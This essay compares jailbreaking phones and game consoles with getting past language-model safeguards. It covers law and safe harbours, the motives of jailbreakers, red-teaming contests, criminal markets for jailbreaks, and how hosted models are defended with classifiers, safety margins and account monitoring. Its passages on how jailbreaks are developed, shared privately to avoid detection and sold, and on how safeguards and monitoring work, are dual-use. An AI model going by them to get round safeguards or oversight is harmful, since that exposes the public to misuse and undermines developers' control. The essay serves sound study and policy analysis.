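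They were right to call it partial, because Perlmutter repeatedly limited her conclusions to the evidence in front of her, and a court could disagree with her. Companies are still trying to use Section 1201 to control what people do with online services. Google sued SerpApi, a company that collects Google's search results without permission. A judge dismissed the case in July 2026 but allowed Google to file it again, according to Techdirt. Reddit has sued SerpApi and the AI company Perplexity on a similar theory. Those cases concern the collection of web pages, but a ruling that expanded "circumvention" to cover it would put AI testers at greater legal risk.

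The same reasoning that protects researchers leaves model developers without a legal option that Sony and Nintendo had. If a jailbreak prompt does not circumvent anything, a website that collects such prompts is probably not trafficking in circumvention tools either. A developer would struggle to bring a case like the one that sent Bowser to prison, even against someone who sold jailbreaks to criminals. It would need another law, such as one against computer misuse or helping with the crime itself.

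The next exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. On October 28, 2026, the U.S. Copyright Office announced that the Register intended to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which needs a full review because of serious opposition (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). That would preserve the exemptions for security research and for jailbreaking phones, TVs, voice assistants and routers.

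Gayed (2026), in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, counts 25 petitions for new or wider exemptions. The Office grouped these, along with medical devices, into ten classes. The classes he names include two for video games and one for jailbreaking smart TVs to remove software that identifies what people are watching, but none for testing AI models. The Office's notice confirms that an existing exemption for academic text and data mining lets researchers at nonprofit institutions break digital locks to compile AI training data. The first comments are due on December 7, 2026.

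### What does bind testers

The rules that matter most to someone testing a commercial model are in its terms of service. A customer who breaks them can lose the account, often with no appeal, and the company may stop them from opening another with the same email address or credit card. It could also sue for breach of contract. Copyright law doesn't protect researchers from any of this. A lawyer for some of the opponents told the hearing that the Office can't "immunize researchers from terms of service violations".

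Losing an account hurts academics in particular, because they may need it for unrelated research. Companies can also change or withdraw a model in the middle of a study, or stop providing information that researchers were using. iPhone owners don't have these problems, because Apple can patch the next version of iOS but can't take back a phone that a researcher already owns.

Computer misuse law is a further risk. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, bans accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the second ban covers people who enter parts of a system that are closed to them, but not people who use permitted access for a forbidden purpose. On that reading, a customer probably does not commit a crime by sending a forbidden prompt through a valid account.

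A banned customer who comes back is in a weaker position. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that the company Power Ventures acted without authorisation when it kept accessing Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop. A court might treat a researcher who opens a new account after a ban the same way. So the conduct Perlmutter found harmless under Section 1201 could still be unlawful under a different statute, and she said her finding was not an approval of it.

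In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. This policy helps people who look for software flaws. It less clearly helps someone who tests whether a chatbot discriminates, and it does not prevent private lawsuits. Governments can also restrict a model without using copyright law, as the US did in June 2026 with its export-control order on Claude Fable 5.

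### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who follow certain rules. In March 2024 Longpre and colleagues proposed two kinds in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, which supporters of the exemption submitted to the Copyright Office. Under the legal safe harbour, a model developer would promise not to sue people who tested its models in good faith and followed accepted rules for disclosing what they found. Under the technical safe harbour, the developer would promise not to suspend their accounts for this testing. To keep criminals from posing as researchers, the developer could let an independent body such as a university approve testers in advance, or give suspended users a fair way to appeal.

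The paper acknowledged that a legal safe harbour alone would not stop account suspensions, and Perlmutter quoted that passage in support of her refusal. This is a fair point against a copyright exemption, but it is also the best argument for the technical safe harbour, because a researcher whose account is suspended cannot test the model even if protected from lawsuits.

In January 2026 HackerOne published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise for companies. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith testing of its AI systems as authorised, to take no legal action over it and to waive conflicting terms of service. Liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act depends on authorisation. Authorisation would also help testers meet the condition in the security research exemption that had excluded most AI testers.

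The promise is voluntary and covers only systems that the company controls. If a bank builds a chatbot on another company's model, the bank can authorise tests of its own chatbot, but it can't stop the model's developer from closing an account. HackerOne described the reverse problem to the Copyright Office in 2024, in which a developer may invite outside testing of its model but the businesses that use the model haven't agreed to any.

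## How did the device contests end?

Lawsuits stopped some people from selling tools, but they rarely ended a contest. Some device makers started offering what customers had been breaking locks to get. Others made the lock too hard for anyone working for free to break. Several lost and put a better lock on the next model. The iPhone is the most complicated case, because people stopped jailbreaking it for several reasons that reinforced each other.

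### The decline of iPhone jailbreaking

Google searches give a rough date for the decline. *Ode to Gaolbreaking*, a 2026 vale.rocks blog post by a former jailbreaker, includes a graph of search interest since 2007. Interest climbed quickly to a spike in 2010, peaked in 2012, fell slowly from 2013 to 2020 and then levelled off.

By 2017 some of the best-known iPhone jailbreakers had given up on jailbreaking. Nicholas Allegra, who had run JailbreakMe, told Vice that it was "basically dead at this point". Jay Freeman, the founder of Cydia, no longer recommended it. That November, TNW's *iPhone jailbreaking is pretty much over* (2017) reported that two major collections of software on Cydia had closed, and that nobody had released a jailbreak for iOS 11, which was then two months old. TNW expected jailbreaking to survive only as a hobby for "nostalgic veterans".

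People who had declared iPhone jailbreaking dead were too early. The unc0ver jailbreak of May 2020 worked on every device that ran the current iOS. According to Vice, no jailbreak had done that at its release since iOS 10. Early in 2021, a new version covered every device on iOS 11.0 to 14.3. axi0mX, who had published the 2019 boot ROM exploit, wrote that "iPhone jailbreaking is not dead yet" in a post quoted in Sophos' *Remember the last big jailbreak news?* (2021).

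Search interest did not recover even when most owners could jailbreak their phones again, which suggests that many no longer wanted to. Searches undercount experienced jailbreakers, who already know where to look, but they should be a fair guide to how many newcomers were arriving.

In October 2022 Luca Todesco told the Hexacon security conference that Apple was "seriously winning". In 2024 iDownloadBlog still rejected the idea that jailbreaking was dead. A year later the site's opinion piece *With iOS 26 over the horizon* called jailbreaking "officially a thing of the past". Its writer, who had owned jailbroken devices for 15 years, admitted for the first time that their everyday phone was no longer a jailbroken one.

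### Why people stopped

Apple added the features that people had jailbroken their phones to get. Copy-and-paste came in 2009, wallpaper behind the icons in 2010, screen recording in 2017, dark mode in 2019, home-screen widgets in 2020, a customisable lock screen in 2022 and free placement of icons in 2024. Freeman told Vice that a jailbreak had once provided "killer features" that were almost the reason to own the phone, but by 2017 provided only "a small minor modification".

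According to the 2025 opinion piece, Apple studied jailbreak software and deliberately copied it. Apple may have done so, but the resemblance doesn't prove it, because Android phones had many of the same features and Apple had to compete with those too. David Wang, who wrote the 74-step instructions, was similarly unsure whether the early hackers had influenced Apple's decision to open the App Store. Whatever Apple's reasons, its customers had less to gain from a jailbreak.

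iPhone users in Europe now have even less to gain from jailbreaking, because EU law lets them install other companies' app stores. In *La renaissance du jailbreak*, written after the first jailbreak for iOS 26 appeared, Bada (2026) asked who still needed one when the EU had already partly opened iOS.

Apple's protections also made jailbreaking more of a nuisance for users, who had to wait longer for each jailbreak and stay on old software in the meantime. If a badly written tweak stopped the phone from starting, the owner had to restore it, usually to a newer version of iOS that nobody had jailbroken. iDownloadBlog says that many users lost their jailbreaks this way and then lost interest. The 2019 boot ROM exploit let people with an iPhone X or older install updates and still jailbreak, but iOS 17, released in 2023, did not support those phones.

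Meanwhile, the people who could write a jailbreak were taking jobs. Wang and Chris Wade, who had both worked on the first web-based jailbreak, helped found Corellium, the company Apple later sued over its virtual iPhones. Apple hired Linus Henze, whose unfinished jailbreak for iOS 15 became the basis of Dopamine. So few people had the skills that each departure mattered. Allegra, unaware that Todesco had quit, told Vice that if anybody could revive jailbreaking, it would be him.

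Hiring jailbreak developers contributed to the decline of jailbreaking, but it was also partly a result of it, because developers who had lost interest were easier to hire. The developer known as CoolStar, for example, announced a jailbreak for iOS 15 but never finished it. According to iDownloadBlog, CoolStar had lost interest in the community and only later went to work for Apple.

The remaining cause was that brokers and Apple were offering large sums for exploits. Publishing a jailbreak for free also made the next one harder to write. Pwn20wnd, the main developer of unc0ver, told Vice that iPhones became more secure every year because Apple learned from public jailbreaks and from real attacks.

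Neither high exploit prices nor Apple's new chips can have started the decline, because searches peaked in 2012, three years before a broker publicly offered $1 million for an iPhone exploit and six years before the A12 chip made kernel attacks much harder. The App Store and Apple's new features are more likely causes. Vice reports that the App Store had already reduced interest somewhat when the original iPhone Dev Team began to drift apart. Prices and hardening better explain why jailbreaks later became so rare.

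### Freeman's spiral

Freeman described jailbreaking's decline to Vice as a "death spiral". When fewer people jailbreak their phones, developers have less reason to write interesting tweaks. With fewer interesting tweaks, people have less reason to jailbreak, and more developers leave.

All four causes contributed to the spiral. Jailbreaking lost users because of Apple's new features and the long waits that came with better security. Jobs and high prices drew away the people who found the flaws. Tweak developers depended on both groups, since they needed a working jailbreak to build on and enough users to make the work worthwhile.

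What happened to Cydia and its developers fits this account. Freeman stopped selling software through Cydia in December 2018. According to iDownloadBlog, new tweaks fell from several a week to about one, and many were remakes of old ones. According to vale.rocks, even good tweaks reached too few people to make much money.

Freeman's account explains why jailbreaking did not recover when a new jailbreak came out. There was less to install on a jailbroken phone by then. The account doesn't explain what first made users leave, and it leaves out the feuding between rival jailbreak teams. iDownloadBlog describes this feuding as lasting years and making users take sides. A larger community might have coped with the feuding, but this one was already short of developers.

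### What remains for iPhone owners

Public jailbreaks in late 2026 work only on old phones, old software or both. Lars Fröder's Dopamine 3.0 is the main option for phones from 2018 onwards. He released it on August 7, 2026, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26 Gets First Jailbreak Thanks to Dopamine* (2026). The coverage below comes from TechSpot.

| System | Released | What Dopamine 3.0 covers |
|---|---|---|
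| iOS 17 | September 2023 | Versions up to 17.3.1, on chips up to the A17 |
| iOS 18 | September 2024 | Versions up to 18.7.1, on chips up to the A13 |
| iOS 26 | September 2025 | Only 26.0 and 26.0.1, on A12 and A13 chips |
| iOS 27 | September 2026 | Nothing |

The A13 dates from 2019. No public jailbreak works on the iPhone 16 or 17, according to iClarified (2026). Apple released iOS 27 about five weeks after Dopamine 3.0, so even the owners it covered were soon a generation behind. In the most popular comment under the MacRumors announcement, a reader began by asking whether people were still jailbreaking.

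Professionals can still jailbreak new iPhones. In October 2026 the security firm Calif jailbroke an iPhone 18 Pro running iOS 27.0.1 on stage at Hexacon, where Todesco had shown his slide four years earlier. The jailbreak survived a full restart without help from a computer, which WinFuture's *iOS 27-Hack* (2026) says nobody had managed on current Apple hardware since iOS 9 in 2015. It also got past Apple's new memory protection, according to iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update*.

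Calif used AI models, including some from Anthropic, to analyse Apple's software for flaws. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 18.7.9 and iPadOS 18.7.9* had already credited the firm and Anthropic's Claude with finding a kernel flaw. But Calif kept the October tool private, so hobbyists could not use it, and iOS 27.2 fixed most of the flaws, according to MacTechNews' *Neuer persistenter, untethered Jailbreak für iOS demonstriert*.

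In November, AppleInsider's *Apple's Lockdown Mode thwarted by a new persistent iPhone jailbreak* (2026) described a demonstration of a jailbreak that persisted with Lockdown Mode on, even after an update to iOS 27.2.

Apple made the iPhone too hard to break for people who work in their spare time and give away the result, though not for everyone. AI may make exploits easier to find again, but an exploit still leads to a public jailbreak only if its finder chooses to publish it, and finders now have better offers.

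### Three consoles

Nintendo lost control of the first Switch about a year after its release in March 2017. It had sold roughly 20 million consoles before it began shipping ones with a corrected chip in mid-2018. Modchips later opened the corrected models too, which left Nintendo to rely on network bans and lawsuits.

A device maker can do very well even after hackers break its lock, especially if most customers never try to get around it. Hackers broke both the Wii and the Switch early, yet Nintendo sold just over 100 million Wiis and has sold more than 150 million Switches. Nobody knows how many more games it would have sold if both consoles had stayed locked.

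Microsoft's Xbox One is the opposite case, because its lock held until Microsoft had little left to protect on that model.

The contest over Sony's PlayStation 5, on sale since November 2020, continues. Hackers published the first exploits for its operating system in 2022, and later ones worked on newer versions. The exploits relied on software flaws, which Sony could fix with updates. Some of the flaws became public only after researchers had reported them to Sony for a bounty, so they were useful mainly to owners who had stayed on old software. Those owners had to give up online play and new games that needed the latest version.

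At the end of 2025, secret keys from the PlayStation 5's boot ROM leaked. Sony can't change them in consoles it has already sold. The keys let people decrypt and study the startup code, which may help them find a flaw, but they don't let anyone run unapproved software. The PlayStation 5 has therefore done better than the Switch and worse than the Xbox One.

### Did Microsoft's developer mode remove the motive?

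Microsoft opened a developer mode on the Xbox One in 2016. For a one-time registration fee of about $19, owners could restart an ordinary console in this mode and run homebrew, including emulators of older consoles. Retail games did not run in the mode, so it did not help people pirate them.

If Michael Steil was right that hobbyists do the hard work of breaking consoles, the Xbox One's developer mode served Microsoft very well, because it gave the most capable attackers what they wanted for less than the price of a game. The PlayStation 4 had no such mode, and people considered it jailbroken by 2016.

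However, the Xbox One had already lasted more than two years when the mode opened, longer than either earlier Xbox. Something else must have protected it until then, and its hardware is the obvious candidate. Some hobbyists may have waited, because Microsoft said before the launch that people would eventually be able to develop on any Xbox One. But pirates had no reason to wait, and official support for homebrew had not stopped them on the PlayStation 2.

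The comparison with the PlayStation 4 can't settle the matter, because the two consoles differed in security and popularity as well as in openness to homebrew. Sony sold far more consoles, and many Xbox One games also came out on PC, so an attacker had less to gain from the Xbox.

Engineering probably protected the console more than the developer mode did. It worked before the mode existed and against people the mode could not satisfy. The mode may still have helped in later years by giving skilled hobbyists an easier way to spend their time, at almost no cost to Microsoft.

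### The endings compared

| Case | Ending | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| Aibo robot dog | Demand met | Sony gave owners tools like the ones a hobbyist had written |
| iPhone carrier lock | Demand met | Other US carriers began selling the iPhone in 2011, and Apple sold unlocked ones |
| iPhone restriction on software | Demand mostly met, then attack priced out | Apple added the features, and exploits became scarce and valuable |
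| First Xbox | Lock lost | Cheap modchips and good homebrew |
| Xbox 360 | Lock lost | Attacks on the disc drive and the hardware, until Microsoft's last redesign |
| Wii | Lock lost | Weak protection |
| PlayStation 3 | Lock lost | Sony's signing keys became public |
| Switch | Lock lost | A boot ROM flaw, then modchips |
| Xbox One | Lock outlived its use | Strong hardware, perhaps helped by the developer mode |
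| PlayStation 5 | None yet | Still on sale |

Device makers failed to keep their devices locked in half of these cases, all of them consoles. Console owners wanted free games, and no company that depends on selling games can meet that demand. iPhone owners mostly wanted features, which Apple could add without losing anything.

In most of these contests, people broke a lock when that was the easiest or least expensive way to get what they wanted. They stopped when Sony gave away the Aibo tools, when another carrier sold the iPhone, or when iOS already had the feature they wanted. Where the lock failed for good, somebody had found a method that other owners could repeat easily and cheaply, and each copied game saved them the price of buying it.

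The PlayStation 3 fits this explanation only partly. Once the keys were public, people could copy games cheaply, but saving money does not explain George Hotz's earlier attack, which he attributed to curiosity. The Xbox One also fits poorly, because Markus Gaasedelen hacked it when hardly anyone could save money by doing so. Making a device harder to attack does much less to discourage people who want to be the first to do something difficult than people who want a feature or a free game.

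## Who tries to get past model safeguards, and can the demand be met another way?

Most people who try to get past a chatbot's refusal would probably not call themselves jailbreakers. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, screened 3,270 UK adults in mid-2024 and surveyed 906 who used a chatbot at least once a week. Of those who answered the question about refusals, about 42% had met one. Roughly two-thirds of that group, or 28% of everyone who answered, had then tried to get the refused answer anyway.

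People who jailbroke their own iPhones knew they were doing it, but a chatbot user can attempt a jailbreak just by typing another sentence. Grosse and Ebert counted any deliberate attempt to get an answer that the chatbot had refused, so many of the people they counted may have only reworded their request.

The survey listed three reasons to choose from: entertainment, testing the chatbot's limits and wanting specific information. Between 120 and 129 people chose each reason, and many chose more than one. One person added that they were writing a book and the chatbot would not describe a gory scene. Another said that the chatbot had misunderstood the request and "I was doing nothing wrong". Grosse and Ebert suggest that "exploring a new technology" is a better description of most of this behaviour than "jailbreaking". They are probably right, but they did not report what information people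 wanted, and anyone seeking something dangerous had good reason not to mention it.

### The first enthusiasts

*Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) reports interviews with 28 people who were breaking language models in the weeks after ChatGPT's release. The researchers approached the most active posters first and asked them to recommend others. The group included professors, software engineers, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm.

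Most of them did it in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. Some were worried about the technology and wanted the public to see how easily its safeguards failed. A few tested models for a living, and one hoped to: "I want somebody to hire me to do this." Many also mentioned the attention they got online. About 100,000 people saw a joke that one of them had written with ChatGPT.

Early iPhone jailbreakers gave much the same reasons, apart from the worry about harm. Some of the people who broke model safeguards did so mainly to show that the safeguards didn't work, whereas someone who broke into an iPhone to install themes was not usually trying to prove that Apple's security was bad.

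All the participants said they meant no harm. Inie and colleagues acknowledge that people would be unlikely to admit to a crime in an interview, and they deliberately sought out people who shared their results openly. The study is good evidence about why enthusiasts tried to get past safeguards, but it doesn't show how many other people had worse intentions.

For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from 803 accounts, 79% of which had shared only one. The people behind only 28 accounts kept working on jailbreaks for more than 100 days, and they posted an average of nine prompts each. On r/ChatGPTJailbreak, a Reddit forum with about 13,500 members at the time, the researchers found prompts from only 183 accounts. Ethan Mollick's division of console hackers into a few "elites" who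 make the tools and many "kiddies" who use them seems to fit language model jailbreaking too.

Some of the prompt sharing was competitive. Alex Albert, who ran the prompt-collecting website Jailbreak Chat, told Fortune (2023) that a successful prompt felt "like you just unlocked that next level" of a video game. Visitors voted prompts up or down based on how well they worked, and several thousand people followed Albert's newsletter.

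### Where they went next

By December 2025, r/ChatGPTJailbreak had more than 229,000 members. That month Reddit banned it under a rule that usually covers interference with the normal use of the site, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). Since January 15, 2026, X's terms have forbidden jailbreaking meant to override safety controls, and users who break the rule can lose their accounts. The pseudonymous Pliny the Liberator, one of the best-known model jailbreakers, drew attention to the change.

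Many of the forum's members moved to Discord, a chat service whose groups are often invitation-only. Discord was already an important source of jailbreaks. *PrompTrend* (2025) tracked jailbreaks across several platforms and found that 42.9% appeared there first. Shen and colleagues had also found Discord users asking each other not to post certain prompts publicly, to avoid detection. One family of prompts took 109 days to spread from Discord to the prompt-sharing websites. iPhone hackers held back the flaws they found for the same reason. By closing a public forum, Reddit may have made jailbreaks harder to find for developers as well as beginners.

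A trade in jailbreaks has developed. In IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*, Ryan Aliapoulios of Open Measures, a company that monitors fringe platforms, says people discover jailbreaks on the message board 4chan, develop them together on Discord and sell them on the messaging app Telegram. He says they also advertise on X, though he calls this more of an impression than a finding.

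### Contests and careers

People who enjoy breaking safeguards can now do it for prize money, with the developers' approval. Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh company that tests models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has run public contests on a website called Arena since September 2024. It relaunched the site in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). Those prizes were for indirect prompt injection, which means hijacking an AI agent through material it reads, and not for model jailbreaks in the strict sense.

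A broader contest ran from November 16 to 27. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that 4,508 people took part and made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models. About a quarter of them (1,179) broke a model's safeguards at least once, and they averaged more than 130 successes each.

Contests pay little compared with the market for phone exploits. Gray Swan has paid many winners a total of just over $1 million in two years, while Apple offers up to $2 million before bonuses for a single exploit, so most contestants must want something besides the money. The best performer on the original Arena was a Melbourne lawyer who was good at persuading models not to refuse.

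Arena has about 15,000 people in its Discord channel. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that the number would be shrinking if the company hadn't worked to keep people interested. Attacking an AI agent takes more technical knowledge than fooling a chatbot, so fewer people are able and willing to do it. The new site offers beginners' challenges, certificates and a way into paid testing.

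Some people have already made a career of getting past model safeguards. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) describes researchers who study how to attack models. Several became interested after seeing ordinary users post their jailbroken conversations, and others after entering a competition. Apple hired jailbreakers too, but usually after they had spent years breaking its phones without permission. Contests let model developers find such people much earlier.

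### Criminals

In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) give the most detailed account of criminals. They collected almost 98,000 discussions about AI started on cybercrime forums between November 2022 and December 2025, and analysed about 3,200 closely.

Forum members were fascinated by "Dark AI", their name for chatbots that sellers advertised as having no safeguards. They asked for free access and speculated about the future of hacking, but hardly anyone described using the tools successfully. One much-publicised service soon left the market. People who said they were its developers wrote that it had only ever been an unrestricted chatbot, and that a well-known ChatGPT jailbreak worked as well or better.

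Jailbreaking the mainstream models worked for a while, but from late 2024 forum members complained that methods were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Many turned to open models that they could run themselves, even though these were slower and much less capable. Hughes and colleagues, who are generally sceptical of claims about AI and crime, concluded that safeguards had made things noticeably harder for beginners. More experienced criminals often didn't need a jailbreak, because they wanted help with ordinary programming that any chatbot would give.

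These findings come from discussions up to December 2025. Hughes and colleagues later added a sample running to July 2026, and found that forum members had begun to mention Claude much more often in early 2026. Models have become far more capable since 2025, and attackers have used them more. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* reports that members of a Russian-language forum were discussing Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, the day after its release. ZeroFox also found people on Telegram offering jailbreaks for other Claude models. The company sells intelligence about such threats, and an advertisement doesn't prove that the jailbreak works, but there is clearly demand.

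Other users have political aims. *Say it's only fictional* (2024), published by ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, describes far-right users who jailbroke AI tools to spread hateful material faster. Device jailbreaking was political too, but these users target other members of the public, whereas Jay Freeman's target was Apple.

### The motives compared

| Motive | With devices | With language models | Can the company satisfy it? |
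|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity and fun | The puzzle of an unbroken lock | Testing what a chatbot will say | Partly, through contests |
| Status | Credit for the first jailbreak | Attention online, votes, contest rankings | Partly, through contests |
| A missing feature | Linux, themes, copy-and-paste | Erotic role-play, violent fiction | Mostly, by changing its rules |
| A harmless act that the lock blocks | Running a homemade program | An innocent question that looks dangerous | Mostly, with more accurate safeguards |
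| Free use of a paid product | Copied games | Cheap resold accounts | Only by charging less |
| Money | Modchips, sales to brokers | Prizes, testing jobs, sales to criminals | Partly, through prizes and jobs |
| Proving a point | Owners should control what they buy | Safeguards don't work | Partly, by allowing outside tests |
| Harming somebody | Rare among jailbreakers | Fraud, malware, propaganda, weapons | No |

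Of the motives for jailbreaking consoles, piracy is the hardest to match with a motive for jailbreaking language models. On the cybercrime forums, members resell accounts for the main chatbots, and customers who keep reaching their usage limits look for cheap premium ones. Like people who copy games, they get a paid product for less than its maker charges, but they don't need a jailbreak to do it. On the first Xbox, anyone who removed the lock to run Linux also made it possible to run pirated games. A model developer's payment system is separate from its safeguards, so getting a chatbot to write a gory scene doesn't help anyone avoid the subscription fee.

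With language models, the side effect of hobbyists' jailbreaks is harm rather than piracy. Some of the safeguards that stop a novelist from getting a gory scene also stop a request for malware, so a general method of getting past them may work for both. For example, the supposed developers of the failed Dark AI service admitted that a publicly available jailbreak could replace their product. If criminals depend on jailbreaks made by people who want fun or fiction, as Michael Steil thought pirates depended on Linux hackers, model developers have the same reason to keep hobbyists happy as Sony did.

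### Erotic role-play as a missing feature

Erotic role-play is probably the closest match to the features that early iPhones lacked. Many people want it, and the larger developers have mostly been reluctant to provide it.

In February 2023 the companion chatbot Replika removed erotic role-play after a ruling by Italy's data protection authority. *Me and My Bot* (2026) describes Reddit filling with posts about grief and betrayal, because many users felt they had lost a partner. The closest precedent among devices is Sony's removal of Linux from the PlayStation 3, which also took away a feature people had already paid for. *Me and My Bot* also cites an analysis of more than 3,300 posts by people with romantic AI companions, who wrote less about the romance than about the technical and company decisions that allowed or prevented it.

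People who can't get what they want from a mainstream chatbot can turn to open models and services built on them. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 11,598 open models that lacked effective safeguards. That count includes base models that never had safeguards, one of them with more than 19 million downloads, so it overstates how many models had their safeguards removed. The paper also identified 52 web services built on such models, many of them for erotic role-play or storytelling. One reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month.

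Part of the demand has already been met by services and models other than the ones people were trying to jailbreak. A subscriber to an uncensored role-play service has little reason to try to get past ChatGPT's safeguards. The forum members who gave up on jailbreaks and downloaded an open model also found an easier way to get roughly what they wanted, as did iPhone owners who stopped jailbreaking once Apple added widgets.

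### What developers have tried

Trusted access is meant for professionals whose work looks dangerous to outsiders. Somebody defending a bank may ask a model the same question about a software flaw as somebody attacking it, so the developer has to judge the person as well as the request. Similarly, a vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner may need some of the same knowledge. For cybersecurity, Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, which has several tiers, reserve less restricted models for users the company has approved.

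Professionals clearly benefit from such models. Calif, for example, used Anthropic's Mythos Preview against Apple's new memory protection. But there seems to be no public evidence that trusted access has reduced attempts to jailbreak the models everyone else uses. Criminals began discussing Fable 5 within a day of its launch, while the less restricted Mythos 5 was available to vetted partners. That doesn't show whether trusted access reduces such attempts, because criminals were never going to qualify for it.

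Trusted access also leaves out most hobbyists. Microsoft let anyone with about $19 use the Xbox One's developer mode. A lawyer who breaks safeguards for fun, or an employee of a cannabis farm, has little chance of joining a programme for bank security teams. Steil would have wanted to satisfy these people. The programmes could also increase demand for stolen accounts, since criminals already trade ordinary ones and an account with fewer restrictions would be worth more to them.

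Looser content rules reach many more people. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults that December, but the company missed the date. According to Hughes and colleagues, the image generator of Elon Musk's chatbot Grok was promoted as having very few restrictions on sexual content. In early 2026 people used it to make sexualised and violent images of real people without their consent, and there were calls to ban X, Grok's platform.

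Grok's users didn't need a jailbreak for this, so looser rules did remove one reason to attack the safeguards, but they did so by letting users hurt other people. The case is more a warning about how a company relaxes its rules than an argument against ever relaxing them. An erotic story about two invented adults has no victim, and a developer could allow it while refusing pictures of the user's classmates. The developer would still need a safeguard to separate the two, and some users would attack it. Lin and colleagues found that part of the erotic role-play on uncensored models involved the sexual abuse of children, which no responsible developer could permit at any age setting.

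A developer can also reduce false positives, the harmless requests that its safeguards block. This removes a grievance without giving anyone anything dangerous, but a more lenient classifier usually misses more harmful requests too. In Grosse and Ebert's survey, about half of the people who had tried to get past a refusal said they wanted specific information. The other half gave only other reasons, such as entertainment or curiosity about the limits. This suggests that many people would still have had a reason to try even if the chatbot had answered every harmless question. Some of the information people wanted may also have been harmful.

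OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, on October 29, 2026. According to its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the new version is built on faithfulness to what people intend, within firm limits set by the company. The new version also relies more on the model's judgement and drops much of the detailed guidance on style. A model that understands what a novelist is trying to do should refuse fewer gory scenes, but OpenAI has not promised that. The change is too recent for anyone to know whether it has affected jailbreaking.

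The case for contests is a little stronger, because they offer what many enthusiasts say they want: a hard puzzle, an audience and possibly a job. Developers also learn about weaknesses before criminals do. Here too, nobody seems to have measured whether contestants publish fewer jailbreaks elsewhere. Contests also teach beginners to break safeguards, and a few may later use the skill outside contests.

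### What a developer can't grant

For devices, the claim that meeting demand weakens the attack relied on few people having the skill to carry it out. The skill needed to jailbreak early chatbots was far more common. Hundreds of people wrote jailbreaks in 2023, mostly without special training, so a developer that satisfied nine-tenths of them would still have faced dozens.

Skilled jailbreakers may be getting scarcer. Jailbreaks that once lasted for months stopped working within days, and Fredrikson says fewer people can do the work than in 2024. But he thinks an undergraduate with no technical background could become fairly good at it without years of experience. Hacking the Xbox One was considered harder to learn. If safeguards keep improving, each capable hobbyist will matter more, and developers will have more reason to offer them contests, jobs and sensible rules.

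Model developers can safely meet only part of this demand, a limit device makers hardly faced. Sony could have given its hobbyists Linux, full use of the graphics chip and a set of programming tools, and lost very little. The people it could not satisfy wanted free games, and their piracy cost it sales. A model developer can allow erotica, answer awkward medical questions and give security teams a special model, but it can't help somebody make a nerve agent. No price or age check makes that request acceptable, and trusted access works only if the developer trusts the right people.

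People who want help with chemical or biological weapons are surely a tiny fraction of those who try to jailbreak a chatbot, and they are the least likely to answer a survey, enter a contest or be satisfied by more permissive rules. Meeting the harmless demand won't make them stop, but it may make them easier for a developer to notice, because fewer novelists and bored students will be testing the same safeguards. In Gray Swan's tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, a single jailbreak attempt had a 1.4% chance of getting help with chemical weapons and a 2.9% chance of getting help with biological weapons. Those rates are low for a curious user who gives up after a few attempts, but somebody who badly wants the answer can keep trying until the developer closes the account.

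## How are model safeguards defended, and does it matter who holds the weights?

A developer has several chances to stop a jailbreak of a hosted model (one that runs on the developer's own servers), the last of which is closing the user's account. The developer loses most of those chances when people download a model and run it themselves.

### The layers around a hosted model

Someone who wants Claude Fable 5 to help break into a company's network has to get past both refusal training and the safety classifiers, which means finding wording that the model will answer and the classifiers won't flag. Anthropic says that its safeguards together make the model very difficult to misuse.

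Anthropic may still notice an attacker who gets past both, because it also searches past use for patterns of misuse. Two hundred variations of an odd question about a piece of software look like an attack when they come from the same account, even though one such question would prove little. Anthropic can then close the account and use the attempts to train a better classifier.

This kind of search works only if the developer has kept records of the conversations. Data retention is therefore part of the defence, but it reduces customers' privacy. A hospital or a bank may not want another company to store what its employees type.

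### The safety margin

A signature check either passes or fails, but many of the requests a classifier screens are ambiguous, so the developer has to decide how suspicious a request must look before the classifier blocks it.

Even an accurate classifier can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of every million requests are harmful, and that a classifier blocks 99% of them but also blocks 1% of the harmless ones. It would block 99 harmful requests and almost 10,000 harmless ones.

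Anthropic deliberately accepts some of these false positives. Its cybersecurity classifiers block clearly dangerous requests, such as one for a chain of software exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as a request to find security flaws, which an attacker and a defender might word identically. They also block some requests that Anthropic thinks are probably harmless, a group the company calls the safety margin.

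Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much larger margin than any earlier model. It expected this to frustrate users, but thought it was justified because it would make the model's other abilities widely available. The margin also protects against weak jailbreaks, since a prompt that gets only slightly past the classifier reaches material that was probably harmless anyway. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic said that every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 was of this weak kind, and that nobody had yet found a universal one.

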